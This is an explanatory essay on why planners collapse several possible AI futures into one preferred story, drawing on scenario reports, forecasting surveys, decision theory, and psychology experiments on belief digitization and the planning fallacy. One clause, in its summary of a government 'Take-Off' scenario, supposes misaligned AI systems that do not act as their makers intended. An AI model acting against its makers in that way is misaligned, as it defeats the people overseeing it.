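# Why decision makers collapse several AI futures into one preferred story

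## What does it mean to collapse several futures into one, and when does it do harm?

Single-scenario fixation means planning as if one future were certain while admitting, if asked, that others are possible. People often do this when they have to act before they know what will happen, and they usually choose the most likely or most welcome future. It can happen in any field, from household savings to national budgets. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a hard case because expert opinion about the next five or ten years varies so widely, and because companies and governments have to commit money, staff and laws before they know which future will happen.

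### Scenarios, forecasts and distributions

A scenario describes one way the future could unfold, without necessarily predicting it. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written to help British policymakers, presents five. In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows and few organisations adopt the technology. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030, and misaligned systems, which do not act as their makers intended, pose severe risks. The office gives no likelihoods for the five scenarios and expects the real future to mix elements of several.

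A forecast states what will happen or how likely it is. Other descriptions of the future can easily turn into forecasts, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has had to guard against this for decades. According to the IPCC's *Definitions and Role of Scenarios*, a description of the future becomes a forecast once somebody labels it "most likely".

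A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives an example. In spring 2026 the institute asked a panel of AI experts how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised. On average the experts put 35% on level 8, a "technology of the century" comparable to electricity, 24% on level 9, comparable to agriculture, and 11% on level 10, comparable to the rise of humans. That leaves 30% for all lower levels. The modal outcome is the most likely one, here level 8, but it can still be improbable. The experts thought AI's effect was nearly twice as likely to fall at some other level.

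The median, the point with half the probability on either side, is most often used in AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The panel also forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Quoting 2050 alone omits the condition that AGI arrives this century. Someone who held exactly these numbers would reach an even chance of AGI between 2050 and 2065, at the 62.5% point of the conditional distribution (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5).

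The median outcome can differ from the modal, or most likely, one. In April 2025, the forecasting group AI Futures Project released *AI 2027*, a detailed story of very fast AI progress. The team kept the story centred on 2027 because that was still the lead author's modal year, although his median had already moved to 2028, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by one of the story's co-authors. For arrival dates, the median tends to be later than the mode because the dates cannot fall before today but have a long tail that may stretch decades ahead.

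### Three habits that are easy to confuse

Single-scenario fixation is a fault in planning, and it can occur without overconfidence, which means giving ranges that are too narrow, or probabilities that are too extreme, for the evidence. A person can hold sensible probabilities for three futures and then budget for only one of them. *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski 2018) reviews the psychology and notes that people in experiments on overconfidence seldom give a probability of 0 or 1, so they express some doubt, but less than they should.

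Optimism labelling means giving scenarios names such as "optimistic", "pessimistic", "best case" or "worst case". It is a fault in presentation, or at least a risk. Labelling and fixation can each occur without the other. A laboratory that draws up a "best case" and a "worst case", assigns a probability to each and sets money aside for both is labelling its futures, but it is still planning for more than one. A safety team that prepares for only one kind of catastrophe is fixated, even though it uses no hopeful label.

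Good-versus-bad framing means sorting futures on one scale of desirability instead of by what happens in them. A single survey question can do this. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's overall impact on the United States over 20 years, 57.5% of experts expected it to be somewhat or very positive. Asked about specific effects, 72.7% of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, and 68.4% thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. The overall answer indicates the experts' mood but would be little help to anyone deciding what to prepare for. In the British scenarios, the future named "Open Frontier" brings more economic gain, more job loss and weaker security than "Slow Burn". Whether that is better depends on who is judging, and a ranking would hide that the two futures call for different spending. The Government Office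 for Science instead rates each future on six axes, including security, adoption and labour displacement.

### Two plans and three futures

The harm is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose an organisation must choose between two plans without knowing whether AI progress over the next few years will be slow, continued or rapid. Under Plan A it makes no special preparation, and under Plan B it pays for some early.

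| | Slow progress (45%) | Continued progress (35%) | Rapid progress (20%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0 | 40 | 100 | 34 |
| Plan B | 10 | 15 | 30 | 15.75 |

Slow progress is the most likely future. Someone who considers only that future, as many people in experiments seem to do, compares a cost of 0 for A with 10 for B and picks A. The expected cost weights the cost in each future by its probability and adds the results. For A that is 0.45 × 0 + 0.35 × 40 + 0.20 × 100 = 34. For B it is 0.45 × 10 + 0.35 × 15 + 0.20 × 30 = 15.75. A costs 10 less than B if progress is slow, but 25 or 70 more if it is not, and its expected cost is more than twice B's.

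Real forecasts can also give the favourite less than an even chance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026, economists gave a 47% probability that a "moderate" scenario would best match the world of 2030 and 14% that a "rapid" one would, which leaves 39% for slow progress. A scenario can be the best match of the three without happening as described, so these figures are not the probabilities that each scenario will happen. An earlier survey by the same institute was even further from measuring those probabilities. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that respondents were predicting what share of a panel would choose each scenario, and that the institute then reported those shares as probabilities.

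It matters which single future the planner picks. In the example, continued progress is the median outcome when the futures are ranked from slow to rapid. A planner who considered only that future would compare 40 with 15 and choose B, and a planner who considered only rapid progress would also choose B. So fixing on one future does not always lead to the wrong plan, and a good plan doesn't prove that anybody weighed all three futures. The planner who fixed on the median would still face a budget shortfall if progress turned out to be rapid, because the plan would then cost 30 and they would have budgeted only 15.

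Manski formalizes this kind of choice and calls it "as-if optimization." The planner selects one state of the world and takes the action that is best in it, as if that state were the true one. He draws two consequences that hold whichever state is selected. The first is that the planner will never pay for information. In the example, anyone who could learn in advance which future was coming would choose A for slow progress and B for the other two, at an expected cost of 11.25. Advance knowledge is therefore worth up to 4.5 to a planner who has all three futures in mind, but nothing to one who already treats slow progress as settled.

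The other consequence is that the planner will never diversify, because everything goes to the option that does best in the assumed state. Diversifying doesn't always help. If the organisation could do half of A and half of B at half the cost of each, its expected cost would only be the average of the two, just under 25. Diversifying does help when a loss twice as large is more than twice as bad, or when each extra amount spent on one option brings less benefit than the last. As-if optimization rules it out even in those cases.

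The analysis so far takes the probabilities as given, but many people will not trust probabilities about AI. Some decision rules don't need them. The maximin rule picks the plan whose worst result is least bad, and it again favours B, whose worst result is 30, compared with 100 for the alternative. Regret and break-even calculations offer further checks. B is a robust option, meaning that it does acceptably in all the futures considered. It would still be robust even if another plan did better in every one of those futures.

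### When one story is enough

A single story does not harm the choice when the same action is best in every future. If plan A cost 12 under slow progress instead of 0, plan B would be the cheapest in all three futures, and it would hardly matter which future the planner had in mind.

One story can also serve as a working assumption. Thinking through every future takes effort, and Manski works out when the effort cannot pay. Put all results on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Let p be the probability of the assumed future, and d the lead of the best plan over the runner-up in that future. The chosen plan is worth at least p times its value there, even if everything goes wrong in all the other futures. Any rival is worth at most p times its own value there, plus 1 − p if everything goes right in the others. The most that a fuller analysis could gain is the difference:

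(1 − p) − p × d

In the example, a cost of 0 becomes 1 and a cost of 100 becomes 0, so d is 0.1. With p at 0.45, the formula gives 0.505, or about 50 units of cost, which leaves room for a serious mistake. (The actual loss from choosing A is 18.25.) If the planner were 95% sure of slow progress, the result would be negative, and further analysis could not improve on A. Manski regards this as a limited defence. It requires the assumed future to be probable enough and the analysis costly enough, and another shortcut might cost little more and give better decisions. In practice, it also matters whether the planners state the assumption. If they write "we assume slow progress until the March review", everyone knows what to question and when.

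The remaining use is coordination. People who each handle uncertainty in their own way may fail to agree on anything, and a shared figure helps them act together. Census counts contain errors, but the United States cannot apportion seats in the House of Representatives without one number for each state. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates for Congress what bills will cost, also gives a single figure. In 2017 it predicted that a health care bill would cut federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. It said it aimed for the middle of the distribution of potential outcomes, but gave no range. Manski finds the coordination argument compelling for accounting rules and knows of no other setting where it is. He points out that a society that acts as if it knew the answer has no reason to fund research on the question. He suggests that the budget office publish a low and a high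 estimate, with a point between them chosen by convention if Congress must have a single figure. Coordination doesn't always require a single story, however. The Government Office for Science offers all five of its scenarios as a shared baseline for government departments.

### How to tell from outside

Most planning happens out of sight, so an outsider has to look for traces of it. An organisation that keeps several futures in view can be expected to do five things:

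1. It describes more than one future.
2. It says how likely it thinks each one is.
3. It says what it would do in each.
4. It spends money or staff time on more than one.
5. It names evidence that would change the plan.

The evidence in the last item is a signpost, an observable event that the planners accept in advance as a reason to change course. One example is an AI system finishing a month-long engineering project without help.

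Some of these signs are stronger evidence than others. Describing several futures takes little effort, so it is weak evidence that a planner takes them all seriously. Leaving out likelihoods may be a considered choice, as it is for the Government Office for Science, which holds that calculating probabilities will not resolve the uncertainty when even the range of possibilities is unknown. It leaves policy teams to work out what each future would mean for their own area. Spending and signposts are better evidence, because a planner who treated one future as certain would have no reason to pay for either. Even a budget with only one line can protect against several futures. An organisation that puts everything into plan B pays 10 more under slow progress than it would have paid with plan A, but that 10 buys protection in the other two futures. The relevant spending is therefore money that would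 be wasted if the organisation's preferred future arrived.

A confident public statement is much weaker evidence of fixation, because fixation concerns what people plan, and experts have many reasons to voice more certainty than they hold. Manski collects some from economics. Oskar Morgenstern wrote in 1963 that government statistical offices defended their figures unreasonably because open doubts might endanger their funding. The econometrician Jerry Hausman told a conference in 1988 that a client needs a point estimate and cannot use a bound. Economists also like to repeat a story in which an adviser offered President Lyndon Johnson a likely range and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Manski doubts that audiences are so unable to cope with uncertainty, but an adviser who believes they are will sound sure of the number whatever he or she privately thinks.

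A confident public forecast doesn't show that the speaker has planned for only one future. A chief executive who announces AGI within three years may be giving the year they think most likely, or speaking to investors, and may still have a plan for the case where it takes fifteen. Reporters can also make a forecast sound more confident than it was. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists newspaper articles that implied its authors had been confident of 2027, although they had stressed their uncertainty several times in the scenario itself. Nor do caveats show that a speaker has planned for several futures. People who plan for one future usually grant that others are possible, so a company could put a paragraph on uncertainty into every speech and still have planned for only one.

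## Do people reason only from the possibility they think most likely?

Often they do, at least when they have to draw a further conclusion from something uncertain. People give a sensible figure when asked how likely the weaker of two explanations is, but when they are then asked to predict what will happen next, that explanation has, on average, no apparent effect on their answers. Johnson, Merchant and Keil call this habit belief digitization, comparing such beliefs to computer bits, which can only be on or off. Their paper *Belief digitization* (2020) reports eight studies of it. The planner who compared plans A and B only under slow progress reasoned in a similar way. People do better when they can see all the numbers, and sometimes when they are choosing an action.

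### The snail problem

An earlier conference paper by the same team, *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (2015), describes the task in full. Online participants read about a lake that had lost its sculpin fish and its crayfish. Juga snails cause both losses. Scuta snails cause the loss of sculpin and aspera snails cause the loss of crayfish, so those two species together would also explain what happened. Most people preferred the explanation with one kind of snail. They then estimated, from 0 to 100, the chance that bacteria had also proliferated in the lake.

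The researchers varied how often bacteria occur under each explanation. In the baseline version, bacteria "occasionally" occur under both. In the second version, they "usually" occur under the favoured explanation and "occasionally" under its rival, and in the third this is reversed. Someone who weighs both explanations should give a higher estimate of the chance of bacteria in the second and third versions than in the baseline, while someone who considers only the favoured explanation should do so only in the second.

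One experiment supplied all the numbers, so the right answers can be worked out. The probability that the lake contains juga snails is 65%, and for scuta snails it is 35%. "Occasionally" means about 20% of the time and "usually" about 80%. The chance of bacteria is the chance with each snail, weighted by the probability of that snail:

- Baseline: 0.65 × 20 + 0.35 × 20 = 20%
- Bacteria usual with the likelier snail: 0.65 × 80 + 0.35 × 20 = 59%
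- Bacteria usual with the less likely snail: 0.65 × 20 + 0.35 × 80 = 41%

A person who rounded 65% up to certainty would answer 20, 80 and 20. The average answers, among participants who rated the favoured explanation as the likelier one, were these:

| Experiment | Information about the explanations | Baseline | "Usually" with the favourite | "Usually" with the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participants chose the better one | 50.7 | 71.7 | 48.5 |
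| 2 | Participants gave each a probability | 60.2 | 70.6 | 59.3 |
| 3A | 65% and 35% stated, frequencies in words | 66.0 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| 3B | All probabilities in numbers | 34.3 | 64.8 | 48.0 |

In the first experiment, the favourite's link to bacteria moved the average by 21 points. The effect size d, the difference divided by the spread of the scores, was 0.82, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The rival's link made no detectable difference (d = −0.09). Participants would have been right to ignore the rival if they thought it almost impossible, so in the second experiment they were asked for probabilities. They gave the rival 34% on average but still ignored it when they predicted bacteria (d = −0.04). In Experiment 3A, participants were told the probabilities, and again the rival did not raise their estimates.

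Only in experiment 3B, which gave participants every number, the less likely snail affected their predictions (d = 0.58). Its link to bacteria raised the average prediction by 14 points, compared with the calculated 21, and the more likely snail's link raised it by 30 points, compared with the calculated 39. Participants therefore gave the two snails roughly the right relative weight. Johnson and colleagues conclude that people know the less likely possibility matters but don't use it spontaneously. They suggest that a full set of numbers lets people treat the question as a maths problem.

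The wording of the first three experiments leaves some room for doubt. Participants put the chance of bacteria at 51% to 66% even when both explanations led to it only "occasionally", so they cannot have read that word as 20%. In experiment 3A, changing the word to "usually" for the likelier snail added only 5 points. If participants saw so little difference between the words, the same change for the other snail would have added only about 3 points even if they weighed both snails correctly. That is too little to detect among 91 people whose answers varied widely. Johnson (2017) raises the related possibility, in his doctoral dissertation *Cognition as Sense-Making*, that people did better in 3B because 20% and 80% are so far apart, and not because they had numbers. The first experiment is less open to this objection. Given the probabilities people reported in the second experiment, the rival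 explanation should have moved the first experiment's average by about 11 points, but it didn't move it at all.

Johnson also varied the reason for preferring one explanation. In one study, the rival explanation implied an additional loss that nobody had checked for, which put some people off it. In another, Johnson told participants that 65% of lakes with these losses had juga snails. In both studies, people who favoured the intended explanation ignored the rival. The habit therefore doesn't depend on a preference for simple explanations or on people working out the favourite themselves. The 2020 paper attributes it to the difficulty of simulation. People predict from a hypothesis by imagining a world in which it is true and working out what would happen there, which is hard to do for several worlds at once.

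### The same pattern in market forecasts

In *Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction*, Johnson and Hill (2017) moved the task from snails and bacteria to the stock market, which is closer to planning. Participants read that a foreign leader was considering an increase in public spending, and on average they gave the likelier policy in such stories an 83% chance. They also read whether the American market was "likely" or "unlikely" to rise under each policy. When a rise was unlikely under both policies, they gave it a 29% chance. When it was likely under the favoured policy, they gave it 73%, so this time the wording had a large effect. When it was likely only under the other policy, they gave it 30%, although their own answers implied about 38%. A version about individual companies produced the same pattern, but there the shortfall from the correct figure was not statistically significant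 (p = 0.089).

A 17% chance may seem small enough to neglect. In another experiment, the researchers told participants that analysts put a 70% chance on one policy and 30% on the other, and asked them to predict the level of a market index in three months. Participants predicted a rise of 0.33% in the baseline version and 0.37% when the 30% policy was good for the market. Weighing both policies would have given 1.75%.

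This experiment has a different weakness, which is that someone asked for a single future price may reasonably name the most likely one, and then the 30% policy hardly affects the answer. Johnson and Hill overstate their case when they reply that such a flat result would require everybody to have read the question that way. If half the participants had weighed both policies correctly, the average would have risen by only about 0.7 percentage points, which a sample of 91 could easily miss. But the earlier question about the chance of a rise can't be read that way, and its results were much the same.

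Self-rated investing experience and knowledge made no difference among the 266 people in the combined analysis. But they were all members of the public, so the result is weak evidence about professional forecasters or people who run companies. The evidence is also limited because Samuel Johnson led all of this work on explanations and markets, and it used online participants. Other researchers had found similar errors decades earlier, though, which strengthens the case for a more general habit.

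### Best guesses and single categories

Much reasoning about the future happens in stages, each starting from the previous stage's conclusion. *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973) named one shortcut people can take. The reasoner picks the most likely conclusion at one stage and treats it as true at the next, ignoring the doubt from the first stage.

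The United States Army studied military intelligence work, which has this structure. In *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*, Johnson and Halpin (1974) gave 18 enlisted men 24 problems about an unidentified enemy division. The men sometimes had evidence about the division itself, but at other times they knew only which type of company was present and had to reason from company to battalion to division. The longer the chain, the more their confidence exceeded what the evidence justified.

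People are sometimes too cautious in such tasks. In another experiment that Johnson and Halpin describe, 21 people judged reports from sources of varying reliability. They were generally too cautious about good sources, but they lowered their confidence too slowly as reliability fell, and were usually too confident in reports from the worst sources. People seem to make too little allowance for doubt about an earlier step.

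The cost of discounting too little grows with every step. Suppose a forecast about AI needs five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance, independently of the others. The probability of all five is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.328, or about 33%

Someone who treats each step as settled before considering the next will feel only the doubt about the last one, and may come away 80% confident that all five steps will succeed. That sequence is still the most likely single path, since any particular path with exactly one failure has a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 8%. The forecaster can therefore correctly identify the most likely path even though the odds against it are two to one.

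The 33% figure assumes that the steps are independent. If success at one step makes the next more likely, the true figure is higher, and it could reach 80% if the steps always succeeded or failed together. The 33% is also the probability of the whole sequence, and its ending may be more likely because other routes could lead to the same outcome.

A second line of research concerned categories. In *Predictions from Uncertain Categorizations* (1994), Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross showed people drawings by several children. As Johnson and colleagues recount it, three of the five triangles were by a child called Bob, and people were about 60% confident that a new triangle was his. When they predicted its colour, they relied only on the colours in Bob's drawings and ignored the chance that another child had drawn it. They did this whether or not the researchers first asked whose drawing it was.

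Averages can make reasoning from a single category look more universal than it is. *Decision making under uncertain categorization* (Chen, Ross and Murphy, 2014) reports that when researchers displayed the categories visually, as Murphy and Ross did, a sizeable minority of participants, about 20% to 45%, used more than one.

### When people do weigh several possibilities

Danger is one condition that makes people more likely to consider an improbable category, as Zhu and Murphy (2013) found in *Influence of Emotionally Charged Information on Category-Based Induction*, but it doesn't always have this effect. In earlier experiments, people judged how a stranger, probably an estate agent, would behave in a house, and in most conditions they ignored the possibility that he was a burglar.

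The need to act may help too. Chen and colleagues asked people to choose a book for a professor to take to a meeting with a student. The professor has forgotten which student is coming, but 65% of the class study science and 35% study business. Smith's book is useful to 65% of science students and 3% of business students. Jones's is useful to 41% and 78%. A person who thinks only about science students will take Smith. Weighing both groups gives a different answer:

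- Smith: 0.65 × 65 + 0.35 × 3 = 43%
- Jones: 0.65 × 41 + 0.35 × 78 = 54%

Across stories of this kind, participants made the better choice 56% of the time, well above the rate expected from the category studies but close to the 50% expected by chance. Jones is also the best book for business students, so some people may have chosen it by mistakenly considering only those students. In a follow-up, the researchers added a third book that was best for business students and made Jones the compromise, fairly useful to everyone. They also required participants to report the percentages correctly before choosing. Participants picked the compromise 70% of the time and the business book less than 2% of the time.

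It would be easy to conclude that people reason properly when something depends on it. But Chen and colleagues also ran versions in which the likelier group made up 90% to 95% of the class. With 95% science students, Smith's book in the follow-up has an 83% chance of being useful and the compromise 67%. People still chose the compromise a third of the time. Some of them were probably averaging the figures for the two groups without much regard to how likely each group was. A planner who gives three scenarios equal attention whatever their probabilities would be making the same mistake, and it is the opposite of fixation. (Some may simply have liked a book that would do acceptably for either student, which is the appeal of a robust option.)

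The researchers stated every percentage in these problems, much as Johnson's team did in experiment 3B, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from having to act and how much from having the numbers. Outside the laboratory, people who must act seldom have all the percentages.

### Explaining, imagining and adding detail

The favourite can seem more likely because people have thought about it, as well as because they neglect its rivals. Derek Koehler's review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) covers experiments in which participants explained or imagined an outcome and then judged how likely it was. In one, by John Carroll, people imagined either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning, although nobody had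 learned anything new about the race.

Koehler's explanation is that the task makes people temporarily treat the outcome as true. They then see the problem in terms of that outcome, read ambiguous evidence as support for it, and look for further evidence that bears on it. When they return to whether it will happen, the case for it is fresher in their minds than the case for the alternatives. But an outcome that people struggle to imagine can come to seem less likely, because they take the difficulty as a sign that it won't happen.

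Adding detail to an outcome makes it easier to imagine but less probable. Two events can never be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all, because whenever both happen, each one happens. Judging the combination more likely is the conjunction fallacy, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Their best-known problem concerns Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice as a student. In one test, 85% of participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

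Their experiment with forecasters is more relevant to scenarios. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, they asked 115 people, most of them professional analysts, about events in the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two powers would suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. The invasion supplied a cause for the break in relations, which made the break easier to believe.

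Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. People usually encounter scenarios this way too, without a simpler version for comparison. The Linda problem does show both statements to the same person, but critics such as Gerd Gigerenzer have argued that many people take "probable" to mean something like "plausible". The fallacy becomes less common when participants estimate numbers of people instead. Misreading "probable" is a less convincing explanation for the answers of analysts who were giving percentages.

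A detailed scenario can still be worth writing because it shows what a future would involve and what to prepare for. The mistake is to treat its vividness as evidence that it will happen. Scenario writers may be the most prone to this mistake because they have spent the longest explaining how one outcome comes about, although none of these experiments tested professionals.

### Choosing by stories

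All of these results measure people against probability theory. *Conviction Narrative Theory* (Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett, 2022) questions whether that is the right standard for many real decisions. The paper focuses on radical uncertainty, where nobody can list all the outcomes or assign them probabilities. New technology is one of its examples, because it depends on the insights and lucky accidents of individuals.

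They contrast their theory with the textbook account, using the example of a burglar. Suppose he sees a 20% chance of being caught, which he values at −8, and an 80% chance of getting away, which he values at +3. His expected value is 0.2 × −8 + 0.8 × 3 = 0.8, so he goes ahead. They object that the burglar has no model of the police or the household from which to calculate the 20%, and no common scale for prison, money and guilt.

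Conviction narrative theory holds that people use stories instead, and it describes four processes:

1. People adopt the story that feels right as an explanation of the facts they have.
2. They run it forward to imagine what would follow from each choice.
3. Their emotional reaction to the imagined future moves them to choose, and helps them stay committed afterwards.
4. They pass the story on, to justify the choice and to persuade others.

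The head of a toaster company who is thinking of making blenders might see her firm as complacent or as innovative. Both stories can fit the firm's past, but each leads her to imagine the blender launch going differently. The third step also lets the appeal of a welcome outcome influence her decision. *The role of conviction and narrative in decision-making under radical uncertainty* (Tuckett and Nikolic, 2017), an earlier statement of the theory, stresses that a story makes people feel convinced enough to act. Someone who dwelt on every possibility might never act.

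Defenders of probability, following the statistician Leonard Savage, reply that a probability can express a person's own degree of belief, so it doesn't require a known mechanism. If someone would rather bet on an event than on a coin landing heads, they think the event is more than 50% likely, and offering them further bets would narrow the estimate. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put probabilities on AI's effect by 2040. Johnson and colleagues would answer that people can always produce a number, but without a sound model they may have no good reason to prefer one precise number to another. The Government Office for Science took a similar view of its five scenarios.

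Even if the theory is right about probabilities and accurately describes how people choose, it doesn't follow that a decision maker should rely on one story. The maximin rule doesn't use probabilities, but it still requires the planner to look at every future. A planner who distrusts numbers can still tell three stories and ask how each plan would fare in them.

The experiments also only partly fit the theory. Johnson and Hill see belief digitization as a consequence of thinking in stories, because a story follows only one sequence of events. But their participants ignored a 30% chance that was explicitly stated in the problem. If people think in single stories even then, missing probabilities cannot be the only reason, and supplying the probability of each future will not by itself stop them. In the snail problem, people considered the less likely cause only when they also had figures for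 what would follow from it.

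## Why do hopeful scenarios outweigh pessimistic ones?

Planners usually care which future arrives, unlike people predicting bacteria in an imaginary lake, who have no reason to hope for a particular answer. Much of the evidence on how this affects planners' judgment comes from asking people when they will finish a piece of work. They tend to base their answer on a hopeful scenario, and writing a more pessimistic one barely changes their prediction. Psychologists still disagree about whether hope itself is the cause.

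### The planning fallacy

In 1957, the planners of the Sydney Opera House estimated that it would be finished early in 1963 and cost $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky coined the term *planning fallacy* for people's belief that their own project will go to plan, even though they know that most similar projects have run late.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that students underestimated how long their theses would take, even when asked to imagine the worst case. They asked 37 psychology students who had nearly finished an honours thesis to predict when they would submit it, and when they would submit if everything went as well or as poorly as it possibly could. The 33 who submitted before the study ended had predicted 33.9 days on average but took 55.5. Their worst-case predictions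 averaged 48.6 days. Almost everyone should finish by a worst-case date, but only 49% of the students submitted by theirs.

In a second study, 104 students said how sure they were of finishing by the date they predicted. For academic work they were 74% sure on average, but they finished 37% of it in time. The missed dates alone would be weaker evidence of bias, because the most likely date may fall before the median one, as with arrival dates for AI. More than half of a group could then miss the most likely date even if everyone had judged it correctly.

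The researchers asked another 78 students to say every thought aloud as they made predictions. Plans for getting the work done made up 71% of the thoughts, possible problems 3%, and past problems 1%. Most students could describe an earlier project that had run late when asked. They blamed causes that were more temporary, and more specific to that project, than the causes they gave for a friend's lateness.

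### Adding a worst case

If people are too optimistic because they picture only success, making them picture failure should make them less optimistic. *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) tested this in five experiments with students.

In the first study, 78 undergraduates each chose an assignment due within three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each student to write a best-case, worst-case or realistic scenario of how they would complete it. The students gave the date they would finish if the scenario came true, and then the date they actually expected to finish. The times below are averages in days before the deadline, so a negative number means after it.

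| | Best case | "Realistic" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism, as outside raters scored it (1 to 10) | 8.5 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| Number of problems mentioned | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| Finish if the scenario came true | 2.4 | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| Final prediction | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Actual finish | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The students' realistic scenarios were much like best-case scenarios. Students who wrote a worst-case scenario had just described themselves finishing late, but their final predictions did not differ significantly from those of other students. None of the students predicted missing the deadline, but 20% did.

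Relying on the worst case would not clearly have helped the students. Their worst-case dates tended to be too late and their best-case dates too early, by amounts that did not differ significantly. They also had some reason to dismiss their worst cases, which they rated 4.2 out of 10 for plausibility, compared with 8.6 for their realistic scenarios.

In the second experiment, students seemed to give their pessimistic scenarios little weight even though nobody had told them to make these as bad as possible. The 107 students described how they would complete an assignment, then imagined that this had not happened and wrote a different scenario, and then did the same again. They were free to become more hopeful each time, but the later scenarios were gloomier. The three scenarios implied finishing 1.9, 1.7 and 0.9 days before the deadline. The final prediction averaged 1.7 days, and when the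 researchers analysed all three dates together, only the date from the first scenario helped to account for it. The 92 students whom the researchers later reached had finished 0.98 days early on average, close to the 0.94 days implied by their third scenarios.

The third experiment found no significant evidence that the hopeful scenario has more influence because it comes first. Of the 99 students, some wrote a best case and then a worst case, some wrote them in the opposite order, and the rest wrote neither. Their final predictions averaged 1.95, 1.17 and 2.01 days before the deadline, respectively, and the differences were not significant. Students with earlier best-case dates made earlier final predictions, but their worst-case dates had no detectable influence. This time, the worst cases were significantly more accurate than the best cases. Among students whose completion times the researchers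 obtained, best-case dates averaged 3.0 days before the deadline and worst-case dates 0.4, and the students actually finished about 0.7 days before it.

"More accurate" here refers to averages, in which early and late misses cancel out, so it can hide individual errors. In the thesis study, the students' average worst-case date was closer to the truth than their average best guess. But individual students' worst-case dates were no more accurate, missing by an average of 23.2 days, compared with 22.6 for their best guesses.

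The third experiment found no effect on final predictions, but it could not rule one out. Students who wrote the worst case first predicted finishing about 0.8 days later than the other two groups. With roughly 33 people in each group and widely scattered answers, the experiment could not distinguish a difference that small from chance. Newby-Clark and colleagues reply that samples of similar size were large enough to detect effects in their last two experiments, but the clearest of those effects was a 15-day difference.

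### Plausible pessimism

In the first three experiments, the gloomier scenarios were also less plausible. The fourth varied pessimism and plausibility separately. Researchers asked 98 students to write about completing their own tax returns, supposedly as material for a study of how well people detect exaggeration. In the optimistic scenarios, the student posted the return on April 2, and in the pessimistic ones on April 30, the Canadian deadline. Some students had to make the story plausible and others implausible. The students then predicted when they would really finish.

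In the fifth experiment, 98 other students each read one of these scenarios and the instructions its writer had received, then predicted when the writer would finish. The table shows the average predictions in days before the deadline.

| Scenario | Writers, about themselves | Readers, about the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, plausible | 19.5 | 24.3 |
| Optimistic, implausible | 11.9 | 18.8 |
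| Pessimistic, plausible | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| Pessimistic, implausible | 15.8 | 9.3 |

The writers with a plausible optimistic scenario expected to finish 7.6 days earlier than those with an implausible one, but the plausibility of a pessimistic scenario made no difference to the writers' predictions. Readers, in contrast, predicted 21.6 days on average after an optimistic scenario and 6.4 after a pessimistic one.

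Readers took the pessimistic scenarios into account, but their forecasts were still inaccurate. Where the true completion dates were available, readers of optimistic scenarios predicted that the writers would finish 20.4 days early, and the writers finished 10.9 days early. Readers of pessimistic scenarios predicted 6.1 days early, and those writers finished 13.4 days early. The readers based their predictions on whichever scenario they received, although they knew that an experimenter had dictated its type.

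### Hope, habit or intention

Newby-Clark and colleagues favour a motivational explanation. People want to finish early, so they disregard a pessimistic scenario about their own work however plausible it is. People reading someone else's scenarios have no stake in the result, so they have no reason to disregard the pessimistic ones.

The first three experiments can be explained without motivation. In the second, students rated their first scenario 8.0 for plausibility, the second 4.9 and the third 3.0. Anyone who predicts only from the most plausible possibility, as people did in the snail problem, would use only the first scenario even without preferring it. Most of the case for motivation therefore depends on the tax return experiment. The statistical result that separates hopeful from gloomy stories in that experiment only just reached the usual threshold (p = 0.05). The experiment also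 had no group that wrote nothing, so it doesn't show what the writers would have predicted without a scenario.

Writers and readers may also have differed because readers knew almost nothing about the writers except the story. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that the steps of a tax return are familiar to everyone. That only partly answers the objection, because when people file depends heavily on their habits and on what else they have to do that month, and the writers knew both.

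A prediction about one's own work is partly a decision. A student who writes a plausible account of finishing by April 2 has found a way to do it, and may decide to follow it. A plausible account of a computer crash doesn't give the student a plan to follow.

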